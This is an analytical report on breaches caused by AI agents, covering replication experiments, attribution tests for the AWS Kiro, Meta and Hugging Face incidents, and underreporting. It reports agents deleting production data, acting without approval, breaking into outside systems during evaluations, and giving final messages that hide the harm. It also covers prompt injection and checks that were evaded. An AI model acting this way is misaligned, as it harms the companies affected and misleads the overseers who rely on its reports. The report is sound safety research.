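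AI agents did most of the work of building the replications. They searched for reports, compared them with the most detailed source available and wrote each explanation as a claim. Other agents built a test environment with synthetic data, and a model from a different vendor reviewed it. This produced 108 replications of 96 incidents, 48 of them without an attacker. All but two had at least one control. After each session, ordinary code checked the files, database rows or sent messages to determine whether harm had occurred.

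For a model $M$, Wang and colleagues define the effect of a hazard $H$ on a harm $h$ as

$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid \mathrm{do}(H)] - \Pr[h \mid \mathrm{do}(\neg H)].$$

The first term is the probability of harm when the experimenters put the hazard into the environment, and the second is the probability when they leave it out. "Do" means that they set the condition themselves instead of observing it. A positive difference supports the explanation for that model.

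In the Replit replication, a user asks the agent to repair the executive search in a demo app during a code freeze. The app's tests use the production database and begin by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database, and everything else, including the freeze, stays the same.

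The models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions. Pooled over the models, the estimated effect is therefore

$$\hat{\tau} \approx 0.5 - \frac{0}{15} = 0.5.$$

Models differed widely around this average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 repeated sessions with the hazard or in 30 control sessions, so its estimated effect is zero. However, 60 sessions without harm are still consistent with a harm rate of up to about 6%, by the statistical method Wang and colleagues use.

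The experiment supports the claim that a routine repair can delete data when the database is shared, but it is weaker evidence of what happened at SaaStr. In the experiment, running the tests seems harmless but has a hidden side effect, whereas SaaStr describes destructive commands that followed empty query results. The control also keeps the code freeze, so the comparison cannot show why the original agent ignored it.

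### What the replications found

Wang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, normally running each model three times in each condition. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, compared with at most 1% of control sessions.

Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications, counting later attempts with older or weaker models and with revised environments. In the main runs, the five models caused no harm in 51 of the 108 replications. Older or weaker models then caused the harm in 23 of those 51 with the replications unchanged, which suggests that some of the reported mistakes have become rarer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it could run, compared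 with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same set.

The harm rates differed considerably by cause. For each of the four causes above and the two main kinds of attack, the table gives the lowest and highest rates among the five models in sessions with that hazard.

| Cause | Replications | Sessions with harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious or altered component | 13 | 49–73% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29–44% |
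| Goal overreach | 9 | 21–45% |
| Wrong target | 10 | 17–21% |
| Instruction disregard | 8 | 0–30% |
| Untrusted instruction, such as prompt injection | 43 | 0–28% |

For every model, the replications without an attacker caused harm more often than those of prompt injection. The gap was large for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (26% against 0%) but small for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (29% against 28%). Malicious components had the highest rates of all, so attacks as a whole were not less harmful than incidents without an attacker. A model that has learned to resist injected text can still install a malicious tool at its user's request, or publish something it should have kept private.

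Differences between the individual replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. Switching to another model may therefore do little to reduce harm if the agent can still access the company's production database. However, the models differed in some settings, as the Replit results show.

The goal-overreach experiment recreated the first step of the Hugging Face incident. Seventy agents worked in separate containers, and half of them could not finish because another agent had their decryption key. The configuration listed a message board that nobody had told them to use. Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it. When the configuration listed a read-only mirror instead, no agent posted. In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted despite an explicit rule against messaging other workers. That run also included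 a sentence about scoring, so its rate is not directly comparable with the first run's.

### Warnings and confirmation

Wang and colleagues looked for the hazard in transcripts of 164 harmful sessions by two of the models. In 64 sessions, the hazard had already appeared in a tool's output to the agent. In all 164, the agent acted without first naming the hazard.

They then tested warnings on the replications in which each model had failed most often. Without a warning, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions. Adding a note after each tool output that stated the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would drop the production database, lowered the rate for every model, to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 62% for the others. When the note stated only the fact, without the consequence, the models caused harm in 58% to 82% of sessions. When it repeated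 the user's rule, they did so in 67% to 80%. Neutral text of the same length made little difference, so the improvement did not come just from interrupting the agent.

Somebody has to know about a hazard to write a warning about it. If SaaStr had known that its databases were the same, it could have separated them instead of relying on a warning. Warnings are more useful for hazards that a company knows about but cannot remove, or that a tool can detect automatically before it deletes or publishes something.

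Offering a safe alternative helped mainly when the user mentioned it. The harm rate remained at 67% to 100% when the agent had a command that ran the tests on a temporary database, but fell to between 17% and 60% when the task mentioned that command.

Requiring confirmation prevented all harm in 135 sessions across the five models. The simulated user in these sessions approved only what the task had asked for, so it was probably more reliable than an employee who has to approve many requests a day. Grigorev, for example, let the destroy command proceed because the explanation sounded right. Confirmation can also slow work down. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation and 94 of 234 without any defence, although the other four models finished a larger share with confirmation. These figures pool different replications, so they give only a rough idea of how confirmation affects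 task completion.

Checks in the surrounding program, such as spending caps and lists of permitted actions, also worked well at first, with the models causing harm in 26 of 730 sessions. When Wang and colleagues altered some replications so that the same harmful action took a form the check did not recognise, the models caused harm in 98 of 352 sessions. One check scanned outgoing messages for account balances but missed those in an attachment. A limit on what the agent's credentials can access is harder to get around because it doesn't depend on recognising a particular action.

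### How far the rebuilt settings resemble the real ones

Wang and colleagues had no access to the companies' logs, and public accounts rarely include the model version, the standing instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful step. The builders therefore had to fill gaps with neutral defaults or reconstruct the mechanism. To check how much the results depend on the builder, another model rebuilt 11 incidents from their records without seeing the first versions. The two versions matched in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident repeated.

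Wang and colleagues also ran ten of the destructive-action replications in two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Claude Code, which sometimes behaved differently from the experimental agent. In the replication of the Replit code freeze, both products asked for permission and deleted nothing, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had wiped the data in one of three sessions in the researchers' own setup. Neither product published the internal screenshots or caused harm with an old Terraform state file, the situation behind the DataTalks.Club deletion. With three sessions per product, the tests could easily have missed occasional failures, and the results do not cast doubt on the original accounts.

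Both products failed every time on one replication. A user asked the agents to reorganise documents stored in Apple's iCloud, where some files on the computer were only empty placeholders for files kept online. The agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. The copies passed the user's check because they matched the placeholders exactly.

An agent's final message is an unreliable way to learn of such a loss. The message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 136 harmful sessions and in 18 of GPT-5.6-luna's 49. An employee who reads only that message may close the task without knowing there is a breach to report.

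## When an agent can be said to have caused a breach

A company that discovers a breach has to decide whether an agent, a person or a misconfiguration caused it, and there is usually more than one possible cause. In the Replit case, both the agent's disregard of a rule and the shared database contributed. This judgment, called attribution, determines whether anyone later counts the event as an AI incident.

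### Three tests of cause

Under the *but-for test*, which lawyers apply to many kinds of harm, an agent is a cause of a breach if the breach would not have happened without it. The insurer's 5,000 records would have stayed where they were without the agent, so the agent was a cause. But they would also have stayed there without the attacker's email, or if the insurer had required approval for outgoing mail, so the email and the lack of an approval requirement were causes too. The test provides no way to rank them.

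The *choice test* is whether the agent chose the harmful action. "Chose" means only that the model requested the action when its instructions left other options open. It doesn't imply intent. If an employee tells an agent to delete a particular file and it does so, the employee made the choice. The insurer had asked its agent to answer a claim, and the agent requested the records and the email instead, so the agent made the choice.

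Under the *substitution test*, the access or the procedure caused the breach, not the agent, if a person with the same access would have done the same thing. A claims handler might fall for a fraudulent email, but would be unlikely to attach 5,000 customers' records to the reply.

The insurer's agent therefore caused the leak under all three tests, but the tests may give different results for the customer file it deleted after mistaking it for a duplicate. The file would have survived without the agent, and the agent chose to delete it. However, a clerk working through the same list might well have made the same mistake, in which case the agent would not count as the cause under the substitution test.

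The disagreement arises because the tests use different comparisons. The but-for test compares the outcome with what would have happened without the agent, while the substitution test compares it with what would have happened if a person had done the agent's work. Wang and colleagues' matched controls remove a hazard but keep the agent, so they can't show whether a person would have avoided the harm.

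### The AWS interruption of December 2025

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, became unavailable in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. No report suggests that the outage exposed data.

The Financial Times reported on the failure in February 2026, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. They said Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

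The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises more of the newspaper's report. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

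Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the engineer's role, or set of permissions, was misconfigured, and that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, AWS considered it a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

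The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's rebuttal does not address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the Financial Times also reported that the agent's permissions were part of the problem. If the newspaper's sources are right, the environment would have survived without Kiro or with narrower permissions. Kiro's action and the broad permissions would then both be causes under the but-for test, so "user error, not AI" presents two compatible explanations as alternatives.

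The choice test also points to Kiro if the sources are right. It is unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion itself or only the general task. If the engineer expected the deletion and agreed to it, the choice was partly theirs, as it was partly Grigorev's when he let Claude Code run the destroy command.

Amazon's best argument relies on the substitution test, which is about what a person would have done, but Amazon says only that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. The same is true of nearly every breach through a company's own agent, because a person with the agent's credentials can usually take the same action. If that were enough to clear the agent, hardly any agent could be said to have caused a breach.

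It is harder to tell whether an engineer would have deleted the environment. Someone who knew that customers were using it might have looked for a smaller repair. Under the normal procedure, a colleague would also have had to approve the change and might have objected. But engineers do make destructive mistakes. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its rebuttal does not give the error rates needed to compare work done with and without them.

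AWS later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. According to The Decoder, this fits poorly with Amazon's explanation that user error was the cause. The change seems to be weak evidence against that explanation, since a second reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's.

The newspaper also reported an outage involving Amazon Q Developer. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if something failed inside Amazon without affecting AWS customers.

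### The "Sev 1" exposure at Meta

In March 2026 a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. The news site The Information reported this after seeing internal messages and an incident report. The employee then followed the agent's advice, according to *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Engadget's summary of the story. For almost two hours, engineers could open company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta classified the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level.

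Other accounts describe the incident differently. SentiSense's *Meta Experiences Large Sensitive Data Leak Due to AI Agent Error* claims that the agent itself bypassed Meta's access controls. Speak's *Meta AI Agent Leaks Internal Data in Security Incident* says that an engineer asked the agent to process a confidential design document and that it replied with passages from unrelated internal pages. *AI incident at Meta drives improvements in the security and control*, a summary from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says that an engineer consulted the agent directly and omits the unapproved post.

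The Information's account is the best supported, because it is based on Meta's own incident report and fits what Meta told other journalists. Meta has a motive to play down the agent's part, but The Information had no such motive, and it also reported that an employee made the change that exposed the data.

Meta told The Verge that "The agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question," according to Futurism's *Panic Stations*. Meta also said that a disclaimer had marked the answer as automated, and that the engineer who followed it should have known better or checked further. This understates the agent's role. According to TechYes' *Meta rogue ai agent security incident*, only the engineer who requested the analysis was supposed to see the answer, so posting it was itself an unauthorised action. If that engineer had read it first, they might have noticed the mistake.

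The agent was probably a cause under the but-for test, since the employee acted on its advice, but it was not the only cause. An employee told The Information that other security issues had contributed to the severity, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026).

The choice test doesn't settle whether to blame the agent or the employee, because the agent chose to post the advice and the employee chose to follow it. The answer depends on whether one regards the post or the change to the system as the harmful action.

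On the substitution test, Meta pointed out to The Guardian (2026) that a human could also give bad advice, but this argument has the same weakness as Amazon's. A human colleague might have tried the solution first or admitted to being unsure. Outsiders can't judge whether a competent engineer would have given the same advice unless they know what it was.

The agent's own access mattered little here. In *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, head of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". A company that looks for agent-caused breaches only in logs of its agents' changes would miss an incident like this.

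Meta also said no user data was mishandled, and there are no reports that anyone exploited the access. But employees without authorisation could see the data, which is enough for a breach.

### Attacks carried out by agents

On 14 September 2026 Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach that an attacker had reportedly carried out with an AI agent. *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* says the agent looked for weaknesses in generic files, logged in successfully, and then found a flaw in the application by itself, which let it change personal data and open invoices. The details come from the affected organisation, and the AEPD had not yet analysed them.

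*Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) describes the agent as acting on its own. The AEPD's post supports that description of the agent's search inside the application, but it also says that a third party used the agent as an instrument. The agent chose steps in the attack, but a person started it and may have chosen the target.

The but-for test is inconclusive because the attacker might have broken in by hand or with ordinary hacking software. Under the substitution test, the agent probably did not cause the breach, since a human intruder who got that far would also have looked for a flaw to exploit. It would still be odd to leave the agent out of the record. The AEPD says agents make known techniques faster and more adaptable, and regulators can track that change only if someone records when attackers use agents.

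The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 had no such attacker, because nobody had directed OpenAI's test agents to break in. The agents were a cause under the but-for test, and they chose the attack. People taking a test of their hacking skills would probably not have broken into an outside company to do better on it, so the substitution test also points to the agents. This is the clearest of the five cases, but it does not absolve OpenAI, which built the agents and was responsible for containing them.

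Markovic also reports that Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security evaluations. A misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. As in Amazon's account of Kiro, someone had set up the controls wrongly. The misconfiguration made the access possible, but the models still had to act to gain it.

### The deleted Swedish television season

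The tests are useful only once it is clear that an agent was involved. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company Mastiff had supposedly given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about any AI involvement. The headline nevertheless stated that an AI agent had deleted the season.

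TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion, with no AI involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the episodes needed editing again, which delayed the premiere from November to 2027.

The first story persisted after the correction. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation under the headline, but the text below it still says that an agent wiped out the season. TV4's account is better supported because it rests on an investigation, but the deletion happened on the producer's server, so TV4 presumably relied on Mastiff for some of the facts.

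Wrongly blaming an agent seems uncommon among reported incidents. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed sources available. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after corrections, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and only two, including the Swedish deletion, conflicted with their sources. But this check cannot find breaches that a company attributes to a person without mentioning the agent, because those events are not among the records.

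### How the choice of test changes the record

In the table, "yes" means that a test attributes the event to the agent. The table omits the Swedish case because, according to TV4, there was no agent.

| Event | But-for | Choice | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS interruption | Probably | Yes, if the Financial Times' sources are right | Disputed |
| Meta exposure | Probably | For the post, but not for the change | Unclear |
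| Breach notified in Spain | Unclear | Yes, in pursuit of an attacker's goal | Probably not |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Public databases tend to include an event if an AI system contributed to it. The AI Incident Database lists the Meta exposure as *Incident 1471*, although according to the entry, an employee followed the advice. The OECD's incident monitor lists it too, as *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*. The monitor also counts an attempted attack that caused no damage as an AI incident. In the OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), a model tried to attack another company's system, and the entry lists both a misconfiguration and the model's unauthorised action as causes. The monitor's explanations are AI-generated and do not represent the OECD's official views.

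Researchers' definitions are narrower. Wang and colleagues require that an agent took an action through a tool and that the action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. The Meta exposure meets this definition only if posting the advice counts as causing the harm. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, the agent at Meta did not act, because the exposure depended on the employee's choice to follow its advice. The breach in Spain meets both definitions, although the affected organisation may not have used AI.

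The substitution test is the narrowest of the three in practice, and a company can have good reasons to use it. Engineers investigate a failure mainly to prevent the next one. Amazon, for example, reviews incidents through its Correction of Error process, whether or not they affected customers. An AWS engineer can narrow a role's permissions the same day but cannot retrain the model. Wang and colleagues' experiments also support looking at the agent's surroundings first, because the situation explained far more of the variation in harm than the choice of model did. "Misconfigured access controls" may therefore be an honest and useful answer to the question of what to fix.

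It is a poor answer to the question of how much harm agents add. Suppose that agents wrongly delete something in 2 of every 1,000 maintenance tasks, and that engineers with the same access would do so in 1 of every 1,000. The share of the agents' deletions that would not have happened with engineers doing the work is then at least

$$\frac{0.002 - 0.001}{0.002} = 50\%.$$

When using agents doubles a company's rate of mistaken deletions, nobody can tell which deletions are the extra ones. After each deletion, the company can truthfully write that an engineer might have made the same mistake. If it does so every time, it will record no deletions caused by agents.

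The number of tasks also matters. If agents were as careful as engineers but did ten times as many tasks, there would be ten times as many deletions, yet under the substitution test the agents would have caused none of them.

Many incident forms have a single field for the root cause. The insurer's security team might enter "excessive permissions on a mail account" for the breach of 5,000 records. That would be accurate and would lead to a sensible fix, but someone who later searched the incident log for breaches involving AI would not find this one. A company could avoid this by recording separately whether an agent was involved, what it did and which control failed.

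## What underreporting means and how much of it there is

Underreporting is the gap between the breaches that occur and those that reach the people who should know of them. The insurer's log entry about excessive permissions is an example, because it records the breach but leaves out the agent. If no employee had looked at the outgoing mail that day, the breach would not be in the log at all, which would also be underreporting. The term covers breaches that a company knows about and keeps quiet, as well as those that go unreported without anyone deciding to hide them.

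### Four ways to lose a breach

A breach through a company's agent can drop out of the record at four points:

1. *Detection.* Nobody at the company notices the breach.
2. *Recognition.* Someone notices it but does not realise that an agent was responsible.
3. *Reporting.* The company knows, but tells nobody who has a right to know, such as the regulator or the people affected.
4. *Publication.* Those people learn of the breach, but the public does not.

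Suppose companies' AI agents cause 1,000 breaches in a year. The percentages in the table are invented, and each applies to the breaches remaining from the row above.

| Step | Share that gets through | Breaches left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detected | 40% | 400 |
| Recognised as an agent's doing | 50% | 200 |
| Reported to someone with a right to know | 30% | 60 |
| Made public | 50% | 30 |

The public record therefore contains

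$$1{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 30$$

breaches, or 3% of the total. Deliberate silence is a fairly small part of the loss in this example. If companies reported every breach they recognised, and half of those still became public, the record would grow from 30 to 100. The other 900 would stay out of it.

The missing breaches also differ in who is left uninformed. When a company reports a breach but nobody publishes it, the people affected can still protect themselves. The same may be true of the 200 breaches that companies detected without recognising the agent's role, because a company can report a leak as "an email error". But other customers of the same platform vendor then don't learn about the weakness they share. Nobody can respond to the 600 breaches that went undetected.

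Now suppose that the public record contains 60 breaches the next year. Any one of five changes could have doubled it: actual breaches doubled to 2,000, companies detected 80% of breaches instead of 40%, they recognised the agent every time, they reported 60% of the breaches they recognised, or every reported breach became public. The record would also reach 60 if actual breaches fell to 500 while companies detected 80% of them and reported 60% of those they recognised.

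Estimating the total from the public count is just as uncertain. If we knew all four shares, we could divide the public count of 30 by their product, 0.03, to get a total of 1,000. But if each share could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the total could be anywhere from about 200 to about 5,000. Nobody seems to have measured any of the four shares for AI agents.

Breaches don't always pass through the steps in this order. The Meta exposure became public because a news site saw internal documents, and a model provider may notice a breach before the affected company does. Public records will also contain too many deletions relative to leaks, even if companies are equally open about both, because deletions are easier to notice. If an agent empties a database, an app stops working and somebody investigates, whereas sending out a copy of a file leaves the original in place.

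### Why companies miss what an agent does

An advisory dated 15 October 2026 and rated critical by CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, describes a group of breaches that no victim had noticed (*Advisories*). Several model providers had told the agency that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation on the internet. The models went beyond what their tasks authorised and read business records, including personal data and confidential material.

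The models got in using credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed in application configurations and public code repositories, and through cloud roles with overly broad permissions. Some agents found and used the same exposed credential again in separate operations, so an organisation could miss more than one intrusion. According to CERT-In, none of the affected organisations detected the access. In every case, the model provider discovered it in an internal review and voluntarily disclosed it.

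Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reports that "most" of the companies were unaware, but the advisory itself states that none of them knew. The advisory's statement applies only to the cases the providers disclosed. The advisory also covers a criminal campaign that used freely available AI hacking tools, which CERT-In found through its own searches. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) reports that victims who had only partly fixed their weaknesses were attacked again within days. Those victims must have known that something was wrong.

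The result also partly reflects how the cases reached CERT-In. An organisation that had caught a model in its systems might have complained to the provider or reported the intrusion itself, and its case might then not have counted among the providers' disclosures. The advisory gives no number of cases, and the agents belonged to outsiders rather than to the organisations they entered, so it is poor evidence of how often companies miss breaches caused by their own agents. It does show that agents can read a company's confidential records while the company believes it has had no breach.

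The disclosures also added several breaches to the public record at once, because providers had reviewed their own logs. A provider that had not done this would have had nothing to disclose. As Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) points out, CERT-In named neither the providers nor the organisations, so people whose data the models read cannot tell from the advisory that they were affected.

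Access with a valid credential is hard to notice because security software mostly looks for signs that someone does not belong. Rajesh Chhabra of Acronis, which sells security products, told Business Standard that such access sets off no alarms. Misuse by a company's own agent is even harder to notice, because the agent is supposed to log in and open customers' files all day. The insurer could have set an alarm for any account that opens 5,000 files in an hour. But if the agent had leaked one file a day, its activity would have looked like ordinary work.

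Agents are also hard to identify when they use an employee's credentials, because the log shows the employee's name. An investigator may see that a claims handler deleted a file at 2 p.m. and be unable to tell that the handler's agent did it. Sunil Sharma of Sophos, another security vendor, recommends treating each agent as a separate identity and keeping its logs. This would do little to help companies detect breaches, but it would prevent many of the failures to recognize that an agent caused them.

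A company may know that its agent did something wrong but be unable to find out why. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) explains that agent programs usually log steps such as making a plan or fetching a web page, but not the individual function calls through which an attacker's text would have entered. Developers often cannot foresee which calls will matter in an investigation, and they may turn off detailed logging because it slows the program down or stores private data.

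Their example uses GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that writes research summaries from web pages and a collection of documents. A user complains that one summary contains false information. The model could have invented it, someone could have manipulated a web page, or someone could have planted a false document in the collection. From the log, the analyst can rule out the model and the web pages. To find where the planted document entered the program, the analyst starts with 1,895 function calls that could bring in outside content. The log narrows these to 1,518, which would take hours to check by hand.

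Cai and colleagues built a tool that narrows the search, and an analyst using it found the right call in all eight attack incidents they tried, across five programs. A company without such a tool may stop investigating once it finds that the summary was wrong, and record an attack as a bad answer. The attack may also have begun before the log did, because an attacker can plant text in an agent's stored memory in one session that may do damage in another. If the attacker alters a document directly, the agent's log never shows the change.

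Cai and colleagues studied only programs whose code fixes the order of the steps. In some agents, including the insurer's, the model decides what to do next. Tracing a breach through such an agent is probably no easier, since the same request may lead to different steps the next time.

### What the public catalogues contain

Researchers counting breaches mostly start from what is already public. Kumar and colleagues sort the 487 records in their registry by how each event became known.

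| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure to a vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

A generative AI system itself took the harmful action in 81 of the 184 cases, so it would be a mistake to quote the total as 184 breaches caused by AI agents. In another 59 cases, the generative AI system was the target of the attack or a person acted on its output. In the remaining 44, the system was not generative AI, and most of these cases involved physical machines that act autonomously.

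The figure of 184 does not count victims either, because Kumar and colleagues give one record to a malware campaign, however many companies it hit, and one to a single deleted database. They searched mainly in English and set aside 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source to support them. Some of those leads may have been real but poorly documented breaches.

Wang and colleagues compiled a second catalogue to find incidents they could rebuild. It has 199 incidents that met their criteria, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. In 72 of them, somebody suffered harm outside research and testing. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, 28 came from vendors' own evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports.

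Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection, whereas 76 of the 89 demonstrations were prompt injection. The classification seems fairly reliable, because when another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, the two sets agreed in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker.

One explanation is that prompt injection rarely succeeds against real companies. The searches of the public web support this, since they found few serious attempts to steal data. The other explanation is that victims do not notice the attacks. Disclosure of data is the hardest harm to notice in practice, and it was the most common result of the demonstrated injections, with 44 cases. Among the 72 harmful incidents, however, only 10 involved disclosed data, while 32 involved lost data.

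The catalogue contains 31 times as many harmful incidents without an attacker as harmful prompt injections. If the two were equally common, a prompt injection would have to be 31 times less likely to reach the catalogue. Poor detection is unlikely to explain all of that difference, so failures without an attacker are probably more common. But users can easily miss an attack like EchoLeak, which shows them at most a broken image, so the real ratio could be much smaller than 31 to 1.

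Wang and colleagues' numbers also rose steeply, from 63 eligible incidents in all of 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Most of the growth came from incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Companies used more agents in 2026 and gave them more to do, so the number of actual failures very likely rose. However, the roughly sixfold rise in public cases without an attacker does not show that failures rose as much. More people may have recognised agents' mistakes as such, or thought them worth writing about. Some incidents also took place inside vendors' test environments, and outsiders would not have heard of many of them if the vendors had not published their findings.

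Neither catalogue gives a rate, such as breaches per 1,000 agents per year, because nobody has supplied the number of agents in use. If companies ran 100,000 agents, the 72 harmful incidents would be fewer than one per 1,000 agents over the whole period. If they ran ten million, the rate would be a hundred times lower. Both rates would leave out breaches that never became public.

There is a standard way to estimate the size of a population from two incomplete lists. Ecologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one list has $n_1$ entries, the other has $n_2$, and $m$ entries appear on both, the estimated total is

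$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Two lists of 100 and 80 breaches that share 40 entries would suggest a total of 200.

The method does not work for these catalogues because it assumes that being on one list makes a breach no more likely to be on the other. People who compile catalogues read the same news sites and security advisories, so both lists contain the famous cases and the estimate comes out too low. The method also assumes that every breach has some chance of appearing, but a breach that nobody disclosed has none. Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidates in their search, of which 115 were duplicates, and they warn that the duplicates cannot be used to work out how many events nobody ever disclosed.

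Other fields have had the same limitation for decades. NASA collects voluntary reports about aviation safety, and Kumar and colleagues note that NASA itself says these reports cannot establish how often incidents occur or whether they are becoming more frequent. The reports are still useful for learning how incidents happen.

### What security managers admit in surveys

Surveys can reveal breaches that no catalogue contains, because the respondents are the people who might have kept them quiet. The most relevant surveys come from HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems.

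In a survey of 250 IT leaders that HiddenLayer released in March 2025, 45% of organisations had chosen not to report an AI-related security breach because they were worried about their reputation. In the next survey, of 250 IT and security leaders, 53% said they had withheld a breach report for fear of a backlash, although 85% supported mandatory disclosure (HiddenLayer, 2026). In the same survey, 31% did not know whether their organisation had had an AI security breach in the past 12 months.

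These are percentages of respondents, not of breaches. A manager who withheld one breach out of ten counts toward the 53% just as much as one who withheld all ten. Neither release makes clear whom the respondents failed to tell, which could be a regulator, a customer, the vendor or their own board. It is therefore unclear whether a company that tells its customers but not the press counts as having withheld a report. The 2026 question also seems to have had no time limit, so a single case from years ago could have been enough.

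It is also unclear which organisations answered the 2025 question. In the same survey, 74% of organisations said they definitely knew of an AI breach in 2024. If the 45% is a share of all organisations, and only those with a known breach withheld one, then about 61% of that group did so. If HiddenLayer asked only the organisations with a known breach, then about 33% of all organisations withheld one.

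The increase from 45% to 53% is weak evidence that companies have become more secretive. The wording differed, since HiddenLayer referred to reputational damage in one release and a backlash in the other. Even with identical questions and two random samples of 250, chance could produce a difference of almost nine percentage points. HiddenLayer does not explain in its releases how it found its respondents, so the real uncertainty is larger.

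A bigger problem is that HiddenLayer's definition of an AI breach includes breaches that don't involve agents. In the 2025 survey, respondents most often named malware in AI models downloaded from public repositories as the source, at 45%. Such a breach resembles any other case of malicious software and need not involve an agent. In 2026 HiddenLayer linked only one in eight reported AI breaches to agents. The 53% therefore mostly describes other kinds of breach, which managers may be more or less willing to report than a mistake by their own agent.

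There is reason for some caution about the company's older numbers too. HiddenLayer (2024) announced that 77% of companies in its first survey had identified breaches to their AI in the past year. A year later, it reported that 67% in that survey "definitely" knew of a breach, and presented the new 74% as an increase. Compared with the original 77%, it would have been a decrease. The 77% may have included people who were less sure, which would make the later comparison fairer, but a reader of the two headlines could not know that.

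BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI* (2024) reports that the companies in the first survey had an average of 1,689 AI models in production. Either these companies used AI unusually heavily, or they counted almost any statistical program as an AI model. Either way, the results would not easily apply to a typical company with a few agents.

Small errors in the release and web page for HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* suggest that the marketing department helped present the results. The 2026 release calls 31% "over a third", and the web page advertises research from more than 500 security professionals, twice the number in the release, though the larger number may include people outside the survey. HiddenLayer also sells tools for finding and monitoring AI systems, so it benefits if companies worry about breaches they can't see. That is a reason to check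 the company's wording, but it doesn't make the survey answers false.

The 31% is perhaps the most useful of HiddenLayer's results, because respondents don't improve their image by admitting they don't know whether they had a breach. The true share of organisations that don't know is probably higher. The Indian organisations in CERT-In's advisory, for example, would presumably have answered, wrongly, that they had no breach.

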